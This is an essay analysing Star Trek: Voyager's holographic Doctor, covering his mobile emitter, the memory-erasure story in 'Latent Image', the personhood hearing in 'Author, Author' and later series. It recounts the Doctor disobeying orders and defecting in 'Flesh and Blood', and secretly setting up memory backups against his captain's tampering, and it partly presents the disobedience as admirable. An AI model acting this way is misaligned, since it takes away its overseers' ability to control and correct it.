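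Picardo's worry was still sensible. The Doctor's confinement gave the writers an easy source of sympathy and comedy, and they had to find others once he could leave sickbay. The character seems to have survived the change because he remains vain, fussy and thrilled to be included wherever he goes.

### Keeping future technology

Michelle Erica Green's first review, in 2004, mentioned the crew toasting the Doctor's freedom and didn't object to the emitter. In her later *Retro Review* for TrekToday, she likes the idea of a mobile Doctor and doesn't mind that it comes from what she calls magical technology. But she writes that Janeway could presumably take the emitter apart and copy it as easily as Starling stripped the timeship. Since the story is about the danger of letting people have devices from centuries in the future, Green finds it odd that everyone overlooks this one.

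It's a fair criticism, and Janeway makes it worse by telling Starling that he used technology he "never should have had", since she is doing the same. Bennett made the related point at Reactor that Braxton won't take Voyager home because of the Temporal Prime Directive, yet he leaves a piece of 29th-century equipment behind without mentioning it. Nothing in the recaps suggests that he knows about it.

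In Janeway's defence, she keeps one device for one member of her crew and doesn't build an industry on it as Starling did with his stolen technology. She couldn't anyway, since Memory Alpha says the crew generally understood that copying it was beyond them. Letting the Doctor leave sickbay also carries no risk comparable to Starling's worst offence, his plan to launch the *Aeon*, which could kill billions of people.

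Later episodes make Green's complaint stronger than it was in 1996, because they show how much one emitter can do. In "Drone", it helps to produce a Borg far more advanced than any the crew has met. In "Timeless", an older Harry Kim, Voyager's operations officer, uses it to power a stolen Borg transmitter and send a message into the past. The message saves Voyager and erases fifteen years of history. Viewers are glad he does it, but it's hard to think of a clearer case of future technology altering the timeline.

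Bennett's own solution is that mobile emitters were only a few years from being invented anyway. A device used in the 29th century needn't be new there, just as people today still use forks. The later series *Star Trek: Picard* gives him some support, because two characters use a mobile emitter in 2401, less than thirty years after "Future's End". But Memory Alpha also reports that the Doctor's emitter was still the only one in 2384, so "a few years" is optimistic. Bennett is probably right to suspect that the real reason was to avoid leaving Picardo on the sickbay set for another four years.

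His novel *Watching the Clock*, which is licensed but not part of the official canon, includes Janeway's own defence. According to Memory Alpha's summary, two agents of the Department of Temporal Investigations, the Federation office that looks into time travel, question her after Voyager gets home and criticise her for using future technology so blatantly. She replies that she had no intention of limiting what her doctor could do just to follow the rules.

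This answer is better than any about alloys or invention dates because it concerns the Doctor. By the time Braxton appears, the Doctor has used the emitter to save several people, and taking it away would confine him to two rooms again. Anyone who thinks of him as a colleague will see why Janeway hesitates. The agents might reply that he is ship's equipment and that she has merely kept an illegal accessory for it. Even if they accept that he is an officer, they could still ask why she didn't mention the emitter to Braxton.

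## The Doctor's standing as a person in later episodes

The fifth-season episode "Latent Image", aired in January 1999, revealed that Janeway had treated the Doctor as ship's equipment only a few months after letting him keep the emitter. The crew had kept this hidden since the end of the third season. Although the Doctor could by then walk anywhere on Voyager, his colleagues could still open his program and remove parts of it.

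### The missing ensign

The Doctor finds a scar on Harry Kim during the crew's annual physicals. It comes from an operation that the Doctor invented but doesn't remember performing. Kim and Janeway say they don't remember it either. As DeCandido recounts in *Latent Image* (2021), the Doctor turns to Seven of Nine, a woman the crew freed from the Borg after the date of the operation. She agrees to help him examine his program, but an hour later she finds him switched off, and he has forgotten asking her. She recovers some deleted pictures of a young ensign, Ahni Jetal, whom he doesn't recognise.

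The Doctor suspects an intruder. Janeway tells him to deactivate himself for safety, so he goes back to sickbay. Before taking off the emitter, he orders the computer to save his last 48 hours of memory and restore them if anyone tampers with him, and he sets a camera to take a picture every five seconds. The pictures show Janeway erasing him.

The Doctor walks onto the bridge and accuses Janeway in front of her officers. Before he got the mobile emitter in "Future's End", he would have had to do this over the intercom. But the emitter doesn't protect him when Janeway says she would do the same again and orders him to shut down so that Torres can rewrite him.

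Her reason is that he had a breakdown. Aliens had shot Kim and Jetal on a shuttle mission, both were dying of the same injuries, and he had time to save only one. He chose Kim, partly because Kim was his friend. Jetal died during the operation, and he couldn't reconcile the choice with the impartiality his program required. One of DeCandido's readers objected that any emergency program should have a rule for breaking ties. Another answered that it surely did, and that the Doctor was troubled because he believed friendship had corrupted his judgment. The second reader seems right. When Zimmerman, the engineer who designed the EMH, first finished the program, it could presumably have picked a patient and gone on to the next. Picardo, quoted in MetaFilter's *Latent Image Rewatch* (2017), liked the idea that the Doctor's adaptive programming would "double-cross him".

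Seven goes to Janeway's quarters to object. Janeway compares the Doctor to a replicator, the machine that makes the crew's food and spare parts, and says he needs repair. Seven replies that she is part machine herself and wonders whether Janeway would disregard her wishes in the same way. She also wonders whether she has picked the wrong person to teach her how to be an individual.

Seven's argument doesn't prove that the Doctor is a person, but it does show that Janeway treats "it's a machine" as if that settled the question. Janeway could answer that Seven has a human brain. She would then have to explain why a brain matters so much, and she doesn't try.

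Janeway had some justification, since the Doctor was the ship's only physician and couldn't function. Few people would blame a captain for sedating a human surgeon in that state, but sedation wears off. Janeway removed a dead colleague from the Doctor's memory, had the crew keep up the lie for eighteen months, and was ready to do it all again after he had objected.

Janeway changes her mind, switches the Doctor back on and tells him the truth, which brings on a second breakdown. Torres is ready to rewrite him, but Janeway decides to let him work through it, as she would anyone else, and the crew take turns sitting with him. After two weeks he seems no better. Janeway is keeping him company on the holodeck with a copy of Dante when she falls asleep. He notices that she has a fever and sends her to sickbay. The episode ends with him reading the book, still not cured.

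DeCandido thinks the episode is almost perfect, but he asks where Kes was, since she had always stood up for the Doctor and would never have accepted the secret. Some of his readers found Janeway's behaviour inconsistent with her earlier respect for the Doctor. One of them defended it, arguing that people can believe they have overcome a prejudice and discover under pressure that they haven't. That explanation fits Janeway, who was happy to toast the Doctor's freedom when it required no sacrifice from her.

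### Holograms made to be hunted

In "Flesh and Blood", a two-part story from the seventh season, Janeway has to deal with holograms who aren't members of her crew. The Hirogen, a species that lives for hunting, have used technology from Voyager to create holographic prey. According to STF Wiki's *Photonic Lifeforms*, they reprogrammed the holograms to experience pain and death, and to learn from each hunt so that they would be harder to catch. Starling had hurt the Doctor once to get information, but the Hirogen kill the same holograms repeatedly for enjoyment.

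One of the holograms, Iden, kills his hunter and begins to free the others. He hopes to settle them on a planet of their own, away from flesh-and-blood beings. The Doctor experiences one hologram's memory of being hunted and takes the group's side. When Janeway proposes to shut them down, he disobeys her orders and defects to Iden's ship, which puts Voyager in danger.

But Iden wants revenge, and his victims soon include people who have never hunted anyone. The Doctor turns against him and destroys him. Donik, a young Hirogen engineer, and Kejal, a hologram, then reprogram the surviving holograms.

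In "Flesh and Blood", the Doctor is right to object to the hunting of holograms but badly wrong about Iden. He expects Janeway to punish him by taking his emitter, but she lets him keep it and treats what he did as an officer's bad decision. In "Latent Image", she had compared him to a replicator. The other holograms are treated more like the Doctor was at the start of that episode, since someone edits them until they are no longer dangerous. Kejal's part in the work makes this easier to accept, though she can't consent for the others.

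### The novel

A few months later, in "Author, Author" (first shown on 18 April 2001), Janeway uses the Doctor's disobedience as evidence in his favour.

Voyager is still tens of thousands of light-years from home, but it now has a video link to Earth for eleven minutes a day. The crew draw lots for three-minute calls to their families. The Doctor draws the first call and uses it to talk to a publisher, Ardon Broht, about his own holonovel, a story that the reader acts out on a holodeck.

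*Photons Be Free* puts the reader in the role of an EMH on a starship called the *Vortex*, whose officers closely resemble Voyager's. In the first chapter, the EMH tries to treat a dying man ahead of an officer with a mild concussion, so Captain Jenkins, who looks like Janeway with dark hair, shoots the dying man. Later she discovers that the EMH has been using 102 gigaquads of memory for music, daydreams and sex, and orders her crew to remove them. In the last chapter, she has him decompiled.

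To leave sickbay, this EMH has to carry a fifty-kilogram mobile emitter the size of a backpack. Memory Alpha explains it as a symbol of the burden of his responsibilities. He hauls it to engineering to deal with an explosion, finds no explosion, and returns to discover that a married officer had sent him away in order to use sickbay for an affair. The real emitter fits in a palm and is the best present the Doctor ever received, so the crew have some reason to feel insulted. It is still a good joke, because an EMH gains little from leaving sickbay if he can do so only to run errands for people who despise him.

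Janeway summons the Doctor and asks whether he feels oppressed. He tells her that the book is about other people. Starfleet has moved the rest of his model, the EMH Mark One, from medicine to menial work, and he wants the public to know. Paris replies to the book with a parody about a lecherous EMH with a comb-over, and uses the Doctor's excuse that any resemblance is superficial. In a quiet talk, Neelix, the ship's cook, finally persuades the Doctor that he can keep his message without humiliating his friends. The Doctor asks Broht for time to revise.

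Broht publishes the draft anyway, and people are soon playing it in thousands of holosuites. According to TrekCore's *Author, Author Synopsis*, Janeway tells him that authors have rights, and he answers that holograms have none under Federation law.

### The hearing

Starfleet could stop Broht by claiming that the novel reveals secrets. Janeway and Tuvok reject this because it wouldn't repair the damage to the crew's reputation. This claim would also have won the case without mentioning the Doctor's rights. They ask for a hearing instead, and an arbitrator listens to both sides over the link.

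Tuvok begins with authorship, citing the Twelfth Guarantee, the part of the Federation's constitution that defines an artist as a person who creates an original artistic work. Broht has told the Doctor how much he loved the novel and can hardly call it unoriginal, so his case depends on the word "person". He says the Doctor is only a program and compares him to a replicator. Tuvok replies that he has never met a replicator that could compose music, paint landscapes or perform microsurgery. The exchange appears in Busser (2020), *'Author, Author' Can Teach Us A Lot About A.I. and Copyright*, an article for StarTrek.com.

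Tuvok's answer refutes the comparison with a replicator, but talent is a poor test of personhood, since many humans can't paint either. In "Life Line", Seven removed the Doctor's singing, poetry, painting and chess so that he would fit into a data stream, as DeCandido's review of that episode notes. He was reluctant to lose them, but he was still recognisably himself without them.

Janeway then has the crew testify to his individuality. They describe his lessons in social behaviour for Seven, his ambition to command the ship in an emergency, and his trip across the galaxy to treat Zimmerman. Janeway tells the arbitrator about the events of "Flesh and Blood", including that the Doctor put her ship at risk. The arbitrator calls this hardly commendable. "No, it wasn't," she says. "But it was Human." In dialogue collected by TrekCore, she also calls him "a person as real as any flesh and blood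 I have ever known."

Janeway's example of the Doctor's disobedience is evidence that he is a person because he had a reason to disobey. He thought that other holograms were suffering and that helping them mattered more than her orders, and he later realized that he had trusted the wrong man. Disobedience alone wouldn't show much, since faulty machines also fail to do what they're told.

This testimony leaves room for doubt, because the witnesses can only describe what the Doctor does. Zimmerman designed the EMH to look and talk like a person, so the Doctor's colleagues might report friendship and ambition whether or not he felt anything. One objection is that Zimmerman was building a temporary substitute for a human doctor and didn't plan for it to write a novel or collapse with guilt over a patient. But a program that learns can acquire habits that nobody planned.

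The arbitrator has the same difficulty. He agrees that the Doctor shows intelligence, creativity, ambition and even fallibility. "But are these traits real," he asks, "or is The Doctor merely programmed to simulate them?" He says he doesn't know. He declines to call the Doctor a person in law, but he extends the legal definition of "artist" to include him. That gives the Doctor control of his work, and Broht must recall every copy.

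His question leaves out the possibility that the traits are both real and programmed. The Doctor's intelligence is the clearest case, since Zimmerman wrote the program and the Doctor really does diagnose patients. It's much harder to say the same of guilt or affection, because they are real only if there is feeling behind the behaviour, and knowing who wrote the code doesn't show whether there is.

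In *Photons (and Drones) Be Free*, an essay from a collection on *Star Trek* and philosophy, Pramik (2016) uses phenomenology, the study of experience from the point of view of whoever is having it, to examine the "life-worlds" of the Doctor and Seven. A life-world is the everyday world as somebody lives in it. The hearing barely covers the Doctor's experience. Nobody asks him what it was like to spend two years in one room, or to find out that his captain had edited his memory. His answers wouldn't have convinced a determined sceptic, but if he were human, a court would normally want to hear them.

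The ruling is also legally awkward. The Twelfth Guarantee defines an artist as a person, but the arbitrator recognizes the Doctor as an artist while declining to call him a person. Plagiarism Today's *Copyright in Pop Culture* considers what this would mean for elephants that paint, or for the monkey whose photograph of itself led to a real lawsuit, and criticizes the episode for raising the problem without resolving it. Busser compares the case with American copyright practice, which in 2019 barred the registration of works that machines produce without enough human involvement. Under that rule, nobody could have owned the novel, and Broht could have gone on selling it.

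Reviewers disagree about whether the compromise is a weakness. In a review of "Author, Author", DeCandido likes the incomplete victory but can't understand why nobody mentions "The Measure of a Man". In that 1989 episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, Starfleet wants to dismantle the android officer Data for research, and a hearing decides that he may refuse. DeCandido says that the episode established Data's sentience, but the judge left that question open and ruled only that Data wasn't Starfleet's property and had the freedom to choose. Tuvok should still have cited the ruling, because an artificial officer's right to refuse being dismantled would have helped the Doctor argue that he could refuse publication.

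The m0vie blog calls "Author, Author" deeply cynical and says it shows a Federation that has made no progress in the twelve years since Data's hearing. This is a little harsh on the arbitrator, who admits his ignorance and warns that the issue of holographic rights "isn't going to go away". But putting the question off is unfair to holograms, because Broht's view is the law until a court decides otherwise, and a hologram who hasn't written a novel gets nothing from the ruling.

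### The other Mark Ones

The Doctor calls the result a "hollow victory" because thousands of copies are already in circulation. The last scene gives a better reason to call it hollow. Four months later, hundreds of EMH Mark Ones, all with Picardo's face, are mining dilithium, the crystal starships need for their engines, on an asteroid. One tells another to ask the operator for *Photons Be Free*, a program he calls "quite provocative".

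In "Author, Author", the Doctor wrote his novel for the sake of the holographic labourers, but the hearing was about who controlled the novel, and the scene in the mine takes place after he has won. /Film's *What Are Photonics?* (2026) is wrong to say that he petitioned for the labourers' autonomy and won, and that the episode settled the issue of hologram rights.

DeCandido thinks the mine is idiotic, and asks why a civilisation this advanced would have holograms swinging pickaxes. The complaint is reasonable, but the image is still effective.

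The Mark One holograms in the mine began as the same program as the Doctor. He became different because Voyager's medical staff died and the crew had to leave him running for seven years, during which he made friends, took up opera and fell out with people. Those friends then testified for him. The arbitrator could call him "no ordinary hologram" because Captain Janeway had spent days explaining why. A Mark One in the mine has no captain to speak for him, and if nobody has ever given him the chance to become unusual, at a hearing he would seem to be exactly the sort of program Broht described.

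The emitter can't help the miners either, because nobody can copy it and it carries only one hologram. Even with more emitters, they would still need Starfleet's permission to leave the mine, where they already have projectors and working bodies. The Doctor's own freedom also depends on Starfleet, since he never gets a ruling that the emitter belongs to him. In the licensed game *Star Trek Online*, which isn't part of the official canon, he sues Starfleet to keep it. According to Memory Alpha, the case starts a movement for the civil rights of holograms and androids.

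### "Prodigy" and "Starfleet Academy"

In the animated series *Star Trek: Prodigy*, the Doctor is serving in 2384 under Janeway, now an admiral, on a new ship called the *Voyager-A*. He has written several more holonovels. A holographic copy of Janeway who can't leave the ship's projectors is slightly envious of his emitter. He needs it less on the *Voyager-A*, because there seem to be projectors everywhere. But when a crew member deliberately overloads the system, every hologram aboard shuts down, and the Doctor vanishes while treating a patient.

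*Star Trek: Starfleet Academy*, which began in January 2026, is set about eight hundred years later. Picardo again plays the Doctor, who now teaches at the academy and by 3193 no longer appears to use the emitter. He has a command code that operates the academy's ship, which suggests that Starfleet considers him an officer.

One of the Doctor's students is another hologram, Series Acclimation Mil, or SAM (Kerrice Brooks). She is 217 days old and comes from Kasq, a world of "photonics", as holograms now prefer to call themselves. The Geek Twins' *Recap Star Trek* (2026) describes her as the first photonic cadet in the academy's history. Her people have sent her to find out whether organics, who created them as servants, can be trusted. The TrekNews.net review *Starfleet Academy Episode 5 “Series Acclimation Mil” Turns Hologram Heartbreak* (2026) adds that the photonics became sentient and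 built their own society after their creators had gone.

Telltale TV's *What to Expect from Star Trek* (2026) takes the existence of Kasq as a sign of great progress in the rights of holograms, probably thanks to the Doctor. The planet's history doesn't support this, since its people became independent when their owners left, without the Federation's involvement. SAM is better evidence, because Starfleet admits her as a cadet and her classmates treat her as one of them. But none of the recaps mentions a law or court decision that makes holograms persons, and it's odd that the first photonic cadet arrives eight centuries after the Doctor's hearing. Perhaps the Federation settled the matter long ago and Kasq's isolation explains the delay, which the first season seems to leave for viewers to assume.

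The people who do treat SAM as a tool are photonics. Her Makers built her for one mission and threaten to bring her home when she is slow to complete it. They also tell her that what she feels is "irrelevant", a line quoted in Ex Astris Scientia's *Starfleet Academy (SFA) Season 1 Reviews*. This is ironic, since former servants founded their society. SAM replies that she will finish in her own time.

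The Doctor is cold to SAM for most of the season because he is still grieving for Belle, who died after an accident in the *Voyager* episode "Real Life". She was the daughter in a holographic family he had created. His grief is revealed in the eighth episode, "The Life of the Stars", when SAM's program is failing because her Makers gave her no childhood in which to learn to cope with anything. She needs someone to raise her. The Doctor hesitates but eventually agrees, and he spends seventeen years with her on Kasq, where time runs so fast that only a short while passes for everyone else.

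Noga Landau, one of the series' showrunners, told Britt in *Why Star Trek Just Returned To An Underrated Tear-Jerker Episode From 1997* that they had offered Picardo the chance to become a father "for real this time". The Doctor would probably dispute that phrase, because he has mourned Belle for eight hundred years. She was a character in a holodeck program, but he shows no sign of having asked whether she was a person.

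The repair also involves a loss that the happy ending doesn't address. Gaia Violo, the series' creator, describes the episode as a goodbye to the first version of SAM. The girl who comes back has SAM's face and seventeen years of new memories, and her friends have to get to know her again. In "Latent Image" Janeway eventually let the Doctor stay himself and suffer, but SAM would have died without the repair.
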